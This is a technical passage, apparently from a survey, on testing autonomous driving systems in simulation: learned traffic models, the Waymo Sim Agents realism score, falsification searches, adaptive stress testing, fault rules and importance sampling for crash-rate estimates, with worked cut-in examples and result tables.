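Newer models learn from much larger collections of recordings and control every road user in the scene. They replace two older methods that *The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge* (Montali, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) criticises. Replaying recorded paths makes other drivers look too aggressive, because a replayed car never gives way when the ego vehicle does something new. Cars that follow a simple rule, such as the widely used Intelligent Driver Model, are too accommodating. A tester would therefore find too many failures with replayed traffic and too few with rule-following cars.

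Many of the leading models work like language models. Pei, Shi and Shen (2025), in *Advancing Multi-agent Traffic Simulation via R1-Style Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*, build on one called SMART, which has 7 million parameters. It cuts recorded paths into short pieces, sorts similar pieces into a fixed vocabulary, and predicts the next piece for each road user from the map and everyone's past movement. The probability of a whole scene is then

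P(S₁, …, S_τ | S₀, C) = ∏_t ∏_i π(k_t^i | S_<t, C),

where k_t^i is the piece that road user i takes at step t, S_<t is the history up to that step, and C is the map and other context. The product over i means that, within a step, all road users choose independently. They can react to each other only at the next step.

*RLFTSim* (Ahmadi, Schofield and colleagues, 2026), whose model also builds on SMART, notes that using half-second pieces of motion may make road users less responsive when a situation changes quickly. In the cut-in example, half a second is the ego vehicle's whole reaction time, during which the gap shrinks by 4.5 m at a closing speed of 9 m/s.

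SMART first learns by behaviour cloning, so it drifts in the way described above. To correct this, researchers let the model drive through a recorded scene by itself. At each step they take its most probable pieces, pick the one that ends closest to the recorded path, and train the model on that choice. This gives the model examples of how to recover from its own small errors.

Diffusion models start from random noise and remove it step by step until a plausible plan is left. *Proposal-Conditioned Latent Diffusion for Closed-Loop Traffic Scenario Generation* (Phoolari, Kara and colleagues, 2026) does this for all reacting road users at once, so their plans can fit together from the start. The method compresses each road user's plan into 32 numbers and begins from separate forecasts for each road user, which reduces the number of steps. The road users carry out the first part of the joint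 plan while the ego vehicle follows its own software, and then the model plans again.

Lu, Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Controllable Sim Agents via Behavior Latents*, address the variety of drivers more directly. They estimate four numbers for each road user from its recorded path, for safety, keeping to the road, speed and acceleration. A scene can therefore include one cautious driver and several hasty ones. The estimates are rough because the method adds random noise with the same variance as the recorded differences between drivers.

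### How a realism score works

The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge is the main public comparison of such models. Entrants receive 1.1 seconds of recorded movement and generate 32 versions of the next eight seconds, with up to 128 road users in each. Montali and colleagues define simulated road users as realistic if their behaviour matches the distribution of real driving. But each scene has only one recorded continuation, so the organisers use the 32 versions to estimate how likely the model was to generate what actually happened.

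They do this separately for several features. For speed, they sort a road user's simulated speeds into bins and look up the share in the bin that contains the recorded speed. Ahmadi and colleagues write the total as

score = Σ_d w_d [∏ P̂_{d,a}(k*_{d,a,t})]^{1/|V|},

where P̂ is the share of simulated values in a bin, k* is the bin of the recorded value for feature d, road user a and time t, and w_d is the weight of the feature. The product runs over the set V of road users and times, and the exponent turns it into a geometric mean.

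In the 2025 version, as Pei and colleagues list it, collisions and leaving the road each have a weight of 0.25. Distance to the nearest object and time to collision each have a weight of 0.10. Red-light violations, distance to the road edge, and each of four measures of speed and acceleration have a weight of 0.05.

Even a perfect copy of the recording scores less than 1, because the bins ignore the order of events. If a car stands still for four seconds and then drives at a steady speed for another four, its speeds split evenly between two bins, so a perfect copy gets 0.5 for speed.

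| Traffic model | Realism score |
|---|---|
| Every road user keeps its speed and heading | 0.3985 |
| SMART | 0.7814 |
| SMART with training on recovery from its own errors | 0.7846 |
| SMART-R1, the model of Pei and colleagues | 0.7858 |
| The recording itself | 0.8330 |

The first and last figures come from Lu and colleagues, who took the last one from a 2024 paper that predates the red-light measure. SMART-R1 led the challenge when its developers submitted it. Ahmadi and colleagues report 0.7867 for their own model, but they set the red-light measure to its maximum for every model, so this figure can't be ranked with the others. Rule-based traffic can also do fairly well, with the simulator SUMO scoring 0.653 on the 2024 version, according to *Systematic Benchmarking of SUMO Against Data-Driven Traffic Simulators* (2025).

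SMART-R1 closes about 89% of the gap between the simplest model and the recording. A little under half of the remaining gap comes from the measures of how road users interact, which matter most for a test that looks for collisions.

SMART-R1 and the model of Ahmadi and colleagues were both trained with the realism score as a reward. Further gains in the score are therefore harder to interpret, since a model can improve on the ten measures without improving on anything else. Ahmadi and colleagues warn that scores may be levelling off partly because the metric is inadequate.

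### Why the score is nearly blind to crashes

Collisions have a quarter of the weight, but differences in collision rate that matter for safety barely change the score. Suppose no recorded road user collides, and each simulated one has a 1% chance of colliding within eight seconds. At 30 miles per hour, a car covers about 0.067 miles in that time, so these simulated drivers would crash about once every 7 miles. The collision measure would still be 0.99, and the total score would be only 0.25 × 0.01 = 0.0025 lower than if they never collided.

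SMART-R1 scores 0.9709 out of 1 on the collision measure. The score falls when simulated road users crash, but also when the model fails to reproduce a contact in the recording, so it does not give a crash rate. If simulated crashes caused the whole shortfall, up to about 3% of road users would collide in each eight-second run.

The recordings are of little help in modelling rare events. Montali and colleagues describe a data set cut from 103,354 segments of 20 seconds, or about 574 hours. At an average of 25 miles per hour, the recording cars would have covered some 14,000 miles. A driver who crashes once every 100,000 miles has roughly a one in seven chance of crashing in that distance. The vehicles around the recording cars add more driving, but even ten times the distance would give only one or two crashes. Waymo also selected these segments from a larger body of driving, so a given situation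 may be more or less common in the data than on the road.

With so few examples, a model's crash rate depends largely on its design. Some entrants to the 2023 challenge removed simulated futures that contained collisions. Montali and colleagues call this "trimming the tail of the distribution", because real traffic includes distracted drivers and close calls. Removing collisions can also delete crashes that the ego vehicle caused, which makes the system under test look safer than it is.

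Other models have the opposite problem. In Lu and colleagues' simulations, 32.5% of road users were off the road, compared with about 17% in the recordings. The gap grew during the run, which suggests that small errors were accumulating. If simulated cars leave the road or swerve more often than real ones, a tester will count failures caused by flaws in the traffic model.

A more realistic traffic model does not always crash less. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) compares a version of SMART with agents that learned mainly by driving among copies of themselves. SMART had the highest realism score, 0.755, but collided more often than the self-play agents. Those agents scored 0.68 without a constraint towards human driving and 0.725 with it. Ahmadi and colleagues found that rewarding SMART only for avoiding collisions and staying on the road lowered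 its realism score slightly, from 0.7804 to 0.7786.

A more direct check is to compare crash and near-miss rates. O'Kelly and colleagues rely on an earlier study by Kuefler and colleagues, which compared adversarially trained drivers with the NGSIM recordings on time to collision, hard braking and collisions, among other measures. Such a comparison can reveal a model that brakes hard far too often, but the recordings are too short to confirm a crash rate of one in a million runs. Testers can also use the scene collision rate, which *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) defines as collisions between simulated road users, excluding the ego vehicle. A high rate is a warning that the traffic model produces crashes by itself.

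Theory can fill some of the gap in the data. Sarkar and Czarnecki (2019), in *A behavior driven approach for sampling rare event situations for autonomous vehicles*, assume that drivers choose imperfectly among their options. In its basic form, their model gives an action with utility u a probability proportional to exp(λu), where λ is how strongly the driver favours higher utility. Given a choice between a safe action and a risky one with a utility one point lower, a driver with λ = 2 picks the safe action 88% of the time. At λ = 0 the choice is random, and at λ = −2 the driver picks the risky action 88% of the time.

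The cut-in model uses three utilities: distance, time to collision and progress. The λ for each can be positive or negative, which gives eight types of driver, including one who cuts in fast, close and with little time to spare. The model can therefore generate behaviour that the recordings lack, but someone still has to estimate how common such drivers are, and an error in that estimate carries over into the failure probability.

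### Conditions outside the model

These models leave out some dangers entirely. Entrants to the Waymo challenge work with a fixed map, observed traffic signals, and the positions and headings of boxes that stand for road users. The boxes don't record gestures, so a police officer waving cars through a red light appears as an ordinary pedestrian. The map doesn't show temporary road closures, and no variable describes standing water or a slippery surface. The 2018 highway model also lacks all of these, although O'Kelly and colleagues say a scenario could include weather.

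The original challenge also leaves out road users who appear after the simulation begins, so a child hidden behind a parked van at the start can never step out. Montali and colleagues acknowledge that a driving system must be careful around such hidden areas and say they plan to add objects that appear and disappear. Until a model includes such objects, simulation will not penalise a system for driving past parked vans too fast.

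Testers can add a missing condition, such as a flooded lane, by hand. To give it a probability, they need to know how often lanes flood, which they may be able to find in weather and road records. They also need recordings of drivers who encountered flooded lanes to learn how other drivers behave around the water.

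## Finding any failure and finding the most likely one

Falsification, the search for any failure, can start without a base distribution. The tester needs only a score that falls as a run becomes more dangerous and a method that uses past scores to choose the next scenario.

### Turning a safety rule into a number

For a simple ban on collisions, the score can be the miss distance, the smallest distance between the ego vehicle and any other road user during the run. Many traffic rules also involve time, and testers often write these in signal temporal logic, a formal language for statements about quantities that change. Its basic statements have the form "this quantity is at least zero". Testers build more complex statements from these using "and", "or", "not" and operators for time such as □ ("always") and ◇ ("eventually").

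The robustness of a formula is the margin by which a run satisfies it, and is negative if the run violates it. The tester computes it from the innermost parts of the formula outwards. The robustness of a basic statement is the value of its quantity. "And" takes the lower of two values, "or" takes the higher, and "not" reverses the sign. "Always" takes the lowest value in its time window, and "eventually" takes the highest.

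Take a rule for the seconds after a cut-in. The gap d to the car in front may fall below 5 m, but the ego vehicle must restore it within 2 seconds:

ψ = □[0,3] ◇[0,2] (d − 5 m ≥ 0).

Suppose the simulator records gaps of 8, 4, 3, 6, 9 and 10 m, one per second.

| Start of the 2-second window | Gaps in the window | Largest gap | Margin over 5 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 8, 4, 3 m | 8 m | 3 m |
| 1 s | 4, 3, 6 m | 6 m | 1 m |
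| 2 s | 3, 6, 9 m | 9 m | 4 m |
| 3 s | 6, 9, 10 m | 10 m | 5 m |

The lowest margin is 1 m, so the run satisfies the rule with a robustness of 1 m. If the ego vehicle had dropped back more slowly, with gaps of 8, 4, 3, 4, 6 and 8 m, the second window would have a margin of −1 m and the run would break the rule. Both runs have a miss distance of 3 m, so that measure can't be used to distinguish them.

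Robustness has drawbacks as a guide for a search. It depends only on the worst moment of the run, so a change at any other moment has no effect unless it makes that moment the worst one. Corso and colleagues warn in their survey that variables with large values can dominate it. If a rule combines a gap in metres with a steering angle in radians, the gap will usually outweigh the angle, and rescaling them requires ranges that the tester may not know.

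### How a search chooses the next scenario

Random search draws each scenario independently of earlier scores. It is the baseline for other methods, and it does poorly when failures are rare.

Simulated annealing makes a random change to the current scenario x. It moves to the new scenario x′ if the cost c, such as the miss distance, is lower. If the cost is higher, it still moves with probability

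exp(−β(c(x′) − c(x))).

With β = 1, the search accepts about 37% of changes that raise the miss distance by 1 m, and with β = 5 it accepts less than 1%. Accepting some bad changes early on lets the search leave a region where the car never crashes but every small change makes the scenario safer.

An evolutionary algorithm keeps a population of scenarios. In each round it favours the most dangerous ones, combines parts of them and changes some values at random. Bayesian optimisation fits a statistical model to the scores so far, which predicts the score of each untried scenario and how uncertain that prediction is. It then runs a scenario that the model predicts to be dangerous or whose score is very uncertain. Choosing each run this way takes more computation, which makes sense when each simulation is slow.

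Fuzzing comes from software testing. The tester stores a set of "seed" scenarios, changes one slightly, runs it, and keeps the result if it is useful. The choice of seed matters. Xu, Pei and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Critical Testing Scenarios for Decision-Making Policies*, recommend choosing seeds by their sensitivity,

ρ = |r_seed − r_δ| / ‖Δ‖,

where r_seed and r_δ are the total rewards that the driving policy earns before and after a random change Δ. If moving one car by half a metre cuts the reward from 40 to 10, the sensitivity is 60 per metre, and further small changes have a good chance of causing a failure.

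Testers often combine these methods. AV-Fuzzer, a baseline in *Causality-aware Safety Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025), first runs an evolutionary search for risky scenarios and then fuzzes around them. AutoFuzz uses the simulator's grammar to keep scenarios valid and a neural network to choose which scenarios to start from and how to change them. Practitioners interviewed for *From Research to Practice* (2026) found AutoFuzz promising but could not yet adopt it, partly because many of their scenarios come from driving logs that their tools cannot freely modify.

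### A search on a full driving stack

*From Conflicts to Collisions* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested version 7.0 of Apollo, driving software from the Chinese company Baidu. Apollo drove along a straight road in a simulated San Francisco with two other cars. A scenario gives each of these two cars a speed for every second and an action: go straight, change to the left lane or change to the right lane.

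The search has two stages. The first looks for conflicts, which occur when two vehicles would reach the same place within 3 seconds of each other. If another car would reach a place up to 15 seconds before or after Apollo, the search slows down or speeds up that car by 1 m/s to bring their arrival times closer. After five rounds, the second stage takes the scenario with the most conflicts and tries to turn them into collisions. For example, it may slow a car in front of Apollo by 2 to 6 m/s within a second.

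The researchers gave each method 1,600 search steps and repeated the experiment three times. They also removed parts of their own method to see which ones mattered.

| Method | Collisions | Collision types | Steps to first collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-stage search | 310 | 11 | 12 |
| AV-Fuzzer | 302 | 5 | 13 |
| MOSAT, an evolutionary search with larger changes | 266 | 9 | 7 |
| Second stage only | 197 | 7 | not given |
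| Second stage only, with random changes | 123 | 4 | not given |

AV-Fuzzer found almost as many collisions as the two-stage search but fewer than half as many types. It scores scenarios by distance, so it keeps selecting those that are already close to a crash, and the new scenarios it derives from them crash in the same way. The two-stage search found between 9 and 12 collision types in its three runs, so its lead over MOSAT is less certain.

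The search built each scenario to be worse than the last, so the 19% of search steps with a collision don't show how often Apollo would crash in traffic. The other cars also follow fixed lists of speeds, so, like replayed traffic, they never give way. Chen and colleagues try to limit this problem by recording only collisions that Apollo caused, but the result then depends on how they decide which ones it caused.

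### Exotic failures and the likelihood term

A common objection to falsification is that it returns bizarre cases. The invented cut-in from the first section makes the reason clear. Its safety measure, for a gap g and a closing speed v, is

f = g − 0.5v − v²/12.

If the tester allows gaps down to 1 m and closing speeds up to 20 m/s, a search that keeps minimising f ends at the smallest gap and the highest speed, where f is about −42 m. No car could avoid this crash, and its density under the base distribution is about 10¹⁷ times lower than that of the most likely crash.

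The remedy is to include likelihood in the cost. Corso and colleagues describe two ways of doing so. In one, the cost is the usual danger score until a scenario fails, and from then on it is −p(x), so the search prefers the failure with the highest density. The other adds a likelihood term to every scenario, with a weight λ that the tester chooses:

c′(x) = c(x) − λp(x).

The second form may be easier to optimise, but it does not work for the cut-in. If λ is below about 5,300, the minimum is still in the extreme corner. Above that, the search settles near the average cut-in, which is safe. Replacing p(x) with its logarithm helps because the logarithm changes more gradually. With λ = 1.5, the search returns a crash at a gap of 6 m and a closing speed of 7.8 m/s. With λ = 2, it returns a cut-in at 12 m and 6 m/s, in which the ego vehicle has 6 m to spare. The best weight is between 1.5 and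 2, but the tester cannot calculate it without knowing where the failures begin.

### Adaptive stress testing

Adaptive stress testing makes failure a requirement, so likelihood only decides between failures. Researchers first used it on a collision-avoidance system for aircraft. In *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation*, Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer (2020) state the problem as

maximise P(s₀, a₀, …, s_t, a_t) over a₀, …, a_t, subject to s_t ∈ E.

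Here s is the state of the simulation and E is the set of failure states, such as collisions. The actions a belong to the environment: the acceleration of a pedestrian, for example, or an error in a sensor reading. A second program, the solver, chooses these actions while the system under test drives as usual. The solver plays a game against the driving system with one move per time step, and it learns from a reward:

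- 0 if the run has reached a failure;
- −α − βd if time runs out without a failure, where α is a large penalty and d is, for example, the final distance between the car and the pedestrian;
- log p(a) at every other step, where p(a) is the probability of the action under the base distribution.

The logarithms make the sum of rewards equal the log-probability of the whole sequence. If three actions have probabilities of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.2, their product is 0.01, and their logarithms add up to log 0.01, or −4.6. The optional term with d guides the solver towards near misses before it has found its first collision. The penalty α has to outweigh any plausible sum of the other terms, since otherwise the solver would get a higher reward by not causing a collision.

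The solver can treat the simulator as a black box. It must be able to restart the simulation, advance it by one step, and check whether a failure has occurred and how likely the last action was. If the solver controls everything random in the simulation, the list of past actions determines the current state, so the solver can use that list in place of a state that the simulator does not expose.

Monte Carlo tree search was the original solver. It builds a tree of action sequences, and from each point it picks the action with the highest value of

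Q + c√(ln N / n),

where Q is the average result after that action, N is the number of visits to that point, n is the number of times the search has tried the action, and c sets how much it explores. After 100 visits, an action that the search has tried 10 times gets a bonus of 0.68c, and one that it has tried 50 times gets 0.30c. The search therefore returns now and then to actions that it has neglected. Since a pedestrian's acceleration can take any value, the search adds new branches only gradually.

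Deep reinforcement learning trains a neural network instead of building a search tree. The network takes in the situation and outputs a mean action, and the solver draws an action near this mean. Training makes actions that led to high rewards more likely. Because nearby situations share network weights, what the solver learns in one carries over to the others, while a tree search has to explore each branch separately.

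Finding the most likely failure requires a probability for every action. Du and Driggs-Campbell (2023), in *Adaptive Failure Search Using Critical States from Domain Experts*, point out that modelling these probabilities may be infeasible when other cars choose among actions such as "change lane" or "brake" and each choice depends on the others. They trained a network on states that people had labelled as dangerous and rewarded the solver for reaching such states. In one of their highway set-ups, the median share of unsafe states in a failing run rose from 21% to 32%. This method searches for runs that look dangerous to people rather than for the most likely failure.

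### The pedestrian crossing

*Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koren, Alsaif and colleagues, 2019) tried both solvers on a car approaching a crosswalk at 25 miles per hour, on a two-lane road with no other traffic. The car follows a modified Intelligent Driver Model, treating the nearest pedestrian in the road as a vehicle to stop behind and ignoring anyone who has not yet stepped into the road. At every step the solver chooses six numbers per pedestrian: acceleration in two directions, and errors in the car's measurement of the pedestrian's position and velocity. The most likely action is zero for all six, so the pedestrian keeps walking straight ahead and the sensors are exact.

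In the first scenario, one pedestrian starts 2 m from the centre of the car's lane. In the second, the pedestrian starts 4 m away. In the third, two pedestrians start on opposite sides, 2 m and 5 m away. A reward closer to zero means a more likely collision.

| Scenario | Tree search: simulator steps | Tree search: reward | Deep learning: simulator steps | Deep learning: reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
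| One pedestrian, 2 m | 491 million | −131 | 0.8 million | −62 |
| One pedestrian, 4 m | 1.85 million | −38 | 0.8 million | −1.7 |
| Two pedestrians | 1.61 billion | −161 | 1 million | −52 |

Deep learning found a more likely collision than tree search every time. Part of the difference comes from the sensor errors, which tree search could not reduce to zero. Without those errors, the tree search rewards would be −71, −15 and −104.

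The difference in simulator steps is harder to interpret. Koren and colleagues write that deep learning needs less than 1% of the steps that tree search needs, but their figures for the second scenario work out to 43%. Their total for tree search is also the average for a single search multiplied by 100, to represent the number of steps needed for confidence in the result. In the second scenario, a single search needed about 18,500 steps to find a collision, far fewer than deep learning used. In the other two scenarios, deep learning used fewer steps even without the multiplication, by factors of about 6 and 16.

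The reward also measures likelihood only roughly. The penalty for each step is log(1 + M), where M is the distance of the action from the average one, in standard deviations. A single action 4 standard deviations from the average gets a penalty of log 5 = 1.6, while four actions at 1 standard deviation each get a total of 4 log 2 = 2.8. The reward therefore steers the solver toward one violent movement, even though the four mild movements have a density about 400 times higher under the normal distribution the researchers assume.

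This solver had to be retrained for every starting position. In *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing*, Koren and Kochenderfer (2019) replaced its network with a recurrent one, which keeps a memory of earlier steps and takes the starting conditions as an input. They trained this one network on random starts, with the car about 26 to 44 m from the crosswalk and moving at 8 to 14 m/s. It also works without access to the simulator's internal state.

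### Whose fault, and could the car have avoided it?

Koren and colleagues blame the pedestrian for the collisions in the first and third scenarios and the car for the one in the second. In the second scenario, the pedestrian walks almost straight ahead, and the car reacts too late because it ignores people on the kerb. An engineer can fix that by making the car monitor the kerb, but learns little from a collision in which the pedestrian turns and walks into the car.

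In *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, Corso, Du and colleagues (2019) found that the method tends to return such unavoidable crashes, including pedestrians who walk into a car that has already stopped. They changed the reward to use Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of formal driving rules from the driver-assistance supplier Mobileye. The rules define a minimum safe distance based on road users' speeds, reaction times and braking abilities, and a proper response once a situation is dangerous, such as braking at or above a certain rate. The new reward counts a collision as a failure only if the car responded improperly in more than a chosen share of time steps.

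The researchers sampled 1,000 action sequences from a solver with each reward. With the original reward, the car behaved properly in most of the collisions. With the new reward, it broke the rules in every collision, and in most of them it did so for more than a quarter of the run. In one example, sensor errors kept the car from stopping for a pedestrian who walked out in front of it.

Humeniuk, Hamdaqa and colleagues (2026), in *Dynasto*, use temporal logic for the same purpose. They discard a collision if the other car cut in or braked at an unsafe distance, or if it accelerated in the ego vehicle's lane from behind. For a car that follows at speed v_f behind one at speed v_l, they define the safe distance as

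(v_f² − v_l²) / (2 × 5 m/s²) + 0.2 s × v_f + 5 m.

This rule discards every crash in the invented cut-in example. At any closing speed, the safe distance is longer than the distance the ego vehicle needs to avoid a collision, so under the rule, any cut-in close enough to cause a crash is the other driver's fault. The average cut-in, at 30 m, is acceptable if the other car drives at 20 m/s and the ego vehicle at 23 m/s, because the safe distance is then 22.5 m. But some of the discarded crashes are avoidable. For example, a cut-in at 11 m with a closing speed of 9 m/s ends in a crash because the ego vehicle, braking at 6 m/s², needs 11.25 m. If it braked at 7 m/s², it would need only 10.3 m and would avoid the crash.

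Blame and avoidability are therefore separate questions, and avoidability is also hard to determine. Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, examined nine collisions of a simulated truck. They classed four as unavoidable because the truck would have had to brake harder than its maximum of 7 m/s². On average, however, the required braking passed this limit only 0.23 seconds before impact, while the time to collision had fallen below 1.5 seconds about 2 seconds earlier. Required braking rises steeply just before almost any crash, including one in which the driver brakes too late. Earlier braking might have prevented some of these four collisions.

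Which crashes should count depends on the tester's goal. Someone looking for faults to fix can set aside crashes that no vehicle could have avoided, but should keep those that a better vehicle would have avoided, whoever caused them. An estimate of the risk to people has to include all crashes, since passengers are hurt whether or not their car was to blame. DoppelTest, another baseline in *Causality-aware Safety Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems*, reduces the problem by running several copies of the same driving system in one simulation, so that if one vehicle causes a crash with another, the fault lies with the system under test.

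The tester decides fault by choosing the numbers in the rule. Corso and colleagues set the reaction time to zero, and Humeniuk and colleagues set it to 0.2 seconds. At 27 m/s, every extra tenth of a second of reaction time adds 2.7 m to the safe distance in the *Dynasto* formula. More cut-ins then count as unsafe, so fewer failures count against the ego vehicle. A developer who chooses these numbers after seeing the results can make a system look better without changing it.

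### One failure, over and over

The second fault Corso and colleagues found is that the search can return the same kind of failure repeatedly. They placed two cars and two pedestrians at a crosswalk and counted any approach closer than 0.5 m as a failure. With the original reward, tree search returned 25 failures, and in all of them a pedestrian came too close to a stopped car.

Their remedy is to give a new failure a higher reward the further it is from those the solver has already found. To measure this distance, the method divides each path into the same number of segments and averages the distances between the centres of matching segments. With this change, 15 of the 25 failures were still the fault of a pedestrian, but in four a car came too close to a pedestrian and in six the second car followed the first too closely. Because the reward now depends on novelty as well as likelihood,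 the solver's best result is no longer necessarily the most likely failure.

Repetition also appeared when Warner and colleagues tested commercial driving software for trucks, in a project with the developer Torc Robotics. In the test, another vehicle cuts in front of the truck, and the solver adds errors to that vehicle's perceived position. When the researchers drew these errors at random, none of 2,000 runs ended in a collision, so the collision rate under that error model is below about 0.15%, with 95% confidence. After training on 1,000 runs, the solver caused a collision in 94.6% of 300 further runs.

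These collisions follow similar patterns and are not especially likely. Their average log-density was −2,870, compared with −1,491 for collisions from a second method, which learns to sample many different failures. The solver also unnecessarily pushed the perceived position to the right before the leftward push that caused the crash. Its success depends heavily on its settings. Changing only the learning rate, which sets how strongly the network adjusts after each batch of runs, moved the share of collisions during training between 3% and 96%.

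Under this formulation, no other failure is more likely than the one returned, provided the solver has found the best solution. Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer describe this as a bound on the likelihood of failures, but acknowledge that the solver can get stuck on a poorer solution. The truck results show that this happens with a real planner. A tester can usually report only the most likely failure that one solver found with one group of settings.

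### The most likely crash in the cut-in

The cut-in has only two variables, so no solver is needed. The density of a normal distribution falls with the distance from the mean, measured in standard deviations. For a gap g and a closing speed v, the square of that distance is

D² = ((g − 30) / 6)² + ((v − 3) / 2)².

The most likely crash is the one with the smallest D. It has to lie on the boundary between safe and unsafe cut-ins, where g = 0.5v + v²/12, because any crash beyond the boundary becomes more likely if the gap grows a little. Putting this expression for g into D² leaves a function of v alone:

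| Closing speed v | Largest gap that ends in a crash | D | Density relative to the most likely crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s | 4.6 m | 4.35 | 61% |
| 6 m/s | 6.0 m | 4.27 | 86% |
| 7.2 m/s | 7.9 m | 4.24 | 100% |
| 8 m/s | 9.3 m | 4.26 | 92% |
| 9 m/s | 11.3 m | 4.33 | 67% |
| 10 m/s | 13.3 m | 4.47 | 37% |

The minimum is at v = 7.2 m/s and g = 7.9 m, about 4.2 standard deviations from the average cut-in. Most of that distance comes from the gap, which is 3.7 standard deviations below its mean, while the closing speed is 2.1 above its mean. On the boundary the two cars touch just as their speeds match, so the most likely crash is also about the mildest one possible, and a tester who studied only this case would learn nothing about severe crashes.

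The result does not measure how often the ego vehicle crashes, because two cars with very different crash rates can have practically the same most likely failure. The density at this point is about 1.7 × 10⁻⁶ per metre and per m/s, which becomes a probability only when multiplied by an area. A second car with a flaw that makes it crash only when the cut-in is within 5 cm and 0.05 m/s of this point would crash in about one cut-in in 60 million. The ego vehicle also crashes in every cut-in that is both closer and faster. Cut-ins up to 1 m closer and up to 1 m/s faster make up about one in 1.3 million, which is 45 times the second car's total, and they are only part of the ego vehicle's failures.

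The most likely point even depends on the scale the tester uses to record the scenario. Suppose the tester records the logarithm of the gap, so that going from 5 to 10 m is as large a step as going from 20 to 40 m. The traffic and the share of cut-ins that end in a crash stay the same, but among crashes the density is now highest at a gap of 9.3 m and a closing speed of 8 m/s. The failure rate does not change with the choice of scale, because it is the total probability of the region in which the car crashes.

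## Estimating the failure rate by importance sampling

In the cut-in example, the total probability p of the region in which the car crashes can be calculated directly. It is the probability that the gap is too small at each closing speed, averaged over all closing speeds. This gives p = 1.4 × 10⁻⁵, or about one cut-in in 73,000. A real driving system has no formula that separates safe scenarios from failures, so the tester has to estimate p from simulation runs.

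### Why counting failures takes millions of runs

Naive Monte Carlo draws n scenarios from P0 and reports the share that fail. Each run contributes a 1 for a failure or a 0 otherwise, and this number has mean p and variance p(1 − p). The share of failures therefore has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n). Dividing by p gives the relative error,

ε = √((1 − p) / (np)), and so n = (1 − p) / (pε²) ≈ 1 / (pε²).

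For a 10% error in the cut-in example, n is about 7.3 million. Those runs would contain about 100 crashes, because np ≈ 1/ε² whatever the failure rate is. If the failure is rarer, the tester needs more runs to collect the same 100 crashes. The 10% is one standard error, so the estimate will be off by more than 10% about a third of the time. To stay within 10% in 95% of cases, the tester needs 1.96² times as many runs, or 28 million.

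### Drawing from a different distribution

Importance sampling draws scenarios from a second distribution with density q, under which failures are common, and corrects for the change. The correction follows from multiplying and dividing by q inside the integral that defines p:

p = ∫ 1{f(x) ≤ γ} p0(x) dx = ∫ 1{f(x) ≤ γ} [p0(x) / q(x)] q(x) dx.

The last expression is an average over scenarios drawn from q, so the tester can estimate it with

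p̂ = (1/n) Σ w(x_i) 1{f(x_i) ≤ γ}, where w(x) = p0(x) / q(x).

The ratio w is the importance weight. If a scenario is 1,000 times as common under q as in ordinary traffic, each failure in that scenario counts as a thousandth of a failure. The estimate is correct on average as long as q can produce every failure that P0 can.

The ideal choice is the base distribution restricted to failures,

q*(x) = 1{f(x) ≤ γ} p0(x) / p.

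Every draw from q* fails and has a weight of p, so a single run would give the exact answer. But the formula for q* contains p, the number the tester wants to know, and drawing from q* requires knowing which scenarios fail. In practice, testers therefore look for a distribution that resembles q* and is easy to draw from.

For the cut-in, a simple choice is to keep the two normal curves and move their centre to the most likely crash, at a gap of 7.9 m and a closing speed of 7.2 m/s. About half the draws then end in a crash. A crash at 6 m and 8 m/s gets a weight of 1.7 × 10⁻⁵, because the new distribution produces such cut-ins about 60,000 times as often as P0 does. The number of runs for a relative error ε is now

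n = (E_q[w² 1{f ≤ γ}] / p² − 1) / ε².

The ratio in the brackets is 6.4, so reaching a 10% error takes about 540 runs, a reduction by a factor of 13,000. This count excludes any runs the tester needs to find the most likely crash.

Causing as many crashes as possible is the wrong goal. If the tester centres the draws on a gap of 2 m and a closing speed of 12 m/s, 98% of the runs crash, but estimating p with a 10% error takes several hundred thousand runs. This is because most of p comes from milder crashes, which this distribution seldom draws and which get very large weights when it does. *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (Arief, Bai and colleagues, 2021) also warns that hitting the failure region more often does not by itself beat naive Monte Carlo.

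### The cross-entropy method

The cross-entropy method looks for a good q by trial runs. The tester first chooses a family of distributions, such as normal curves with adjustable centres. The method then looks for the member of that family closest to q*, measuring closeness by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another. It works in rounds:

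1. Draw scenarios from the current q, which in the first round is P0, and compute the safety measure f for each.
2. Set a provisional threshold so that a fixed share of the runs, say the most dangerous 10%, falls at or below it. If this threshold would be stricter than γ, use γ.
3. Keep the runs at or below the threshold and weight each by p0/q.
4. Refit q to the weighted runs. For normal curves with a fixed spread, this means moving the centre to their weighted average.
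5. Repeat until the threshold reaches γ and q settles. Then draw new runs from the final q to estimate p.

In the first round of the cut-in example, the most dangerous 10% of draws are those that end with less than about 19 m between the cars. The new centre is their average, a gap of 20 m and a closing speed of 4.1 m/s. In the second round, the threshold falls to about 8 m. In the third, more than a tenth of the draws are crashes, so the threshold reaches zero. The centre ends up near the average crash, at a gap of 6.9 m and a closing speed of 7.3 m/s.

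The method needs the graded score to start. A batch of 1,000 runs from P0 has a 99% chance of containing no crashes, and without crashes or graded scores there would be nothing to fit q to.

Importance sampling also gets harder as scenarios get longer. Suppose that refitting accidentally moves each of the 404 driver weights in the highway test by a tenth of a standard deviation, in directions that have no effect on crashes. The importance weights p0/q then vary so much that the tester needs about 57 times as many runs (e^(404 × 0.01)). O'Kelly and colleagues therefore let the average of each driver weight move by at most 0.01 and kept the distributions of starting conditions within a limited range.

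### Results on the highway

O'Kelly and colleagues tested two ego systems among five other simulated vehicles. One relied mainly on lidar, and the other was a neural network that steered from camera images. For the lidar system, a naive run of 1.3 million scenarios served as the baseline. The estimates below are failures per million runs, with standard errors:

| Threshold γ | Naive, 1.3 million runs | Naive, 100,000 runs | Cross-entropy, 100,000 runs |
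|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | 12 ± 3 | 20 ± 14 | 20 ± 9 |
| 0.15 | 81 ± 8 | 100 ± 32 | 66 ± 15 |
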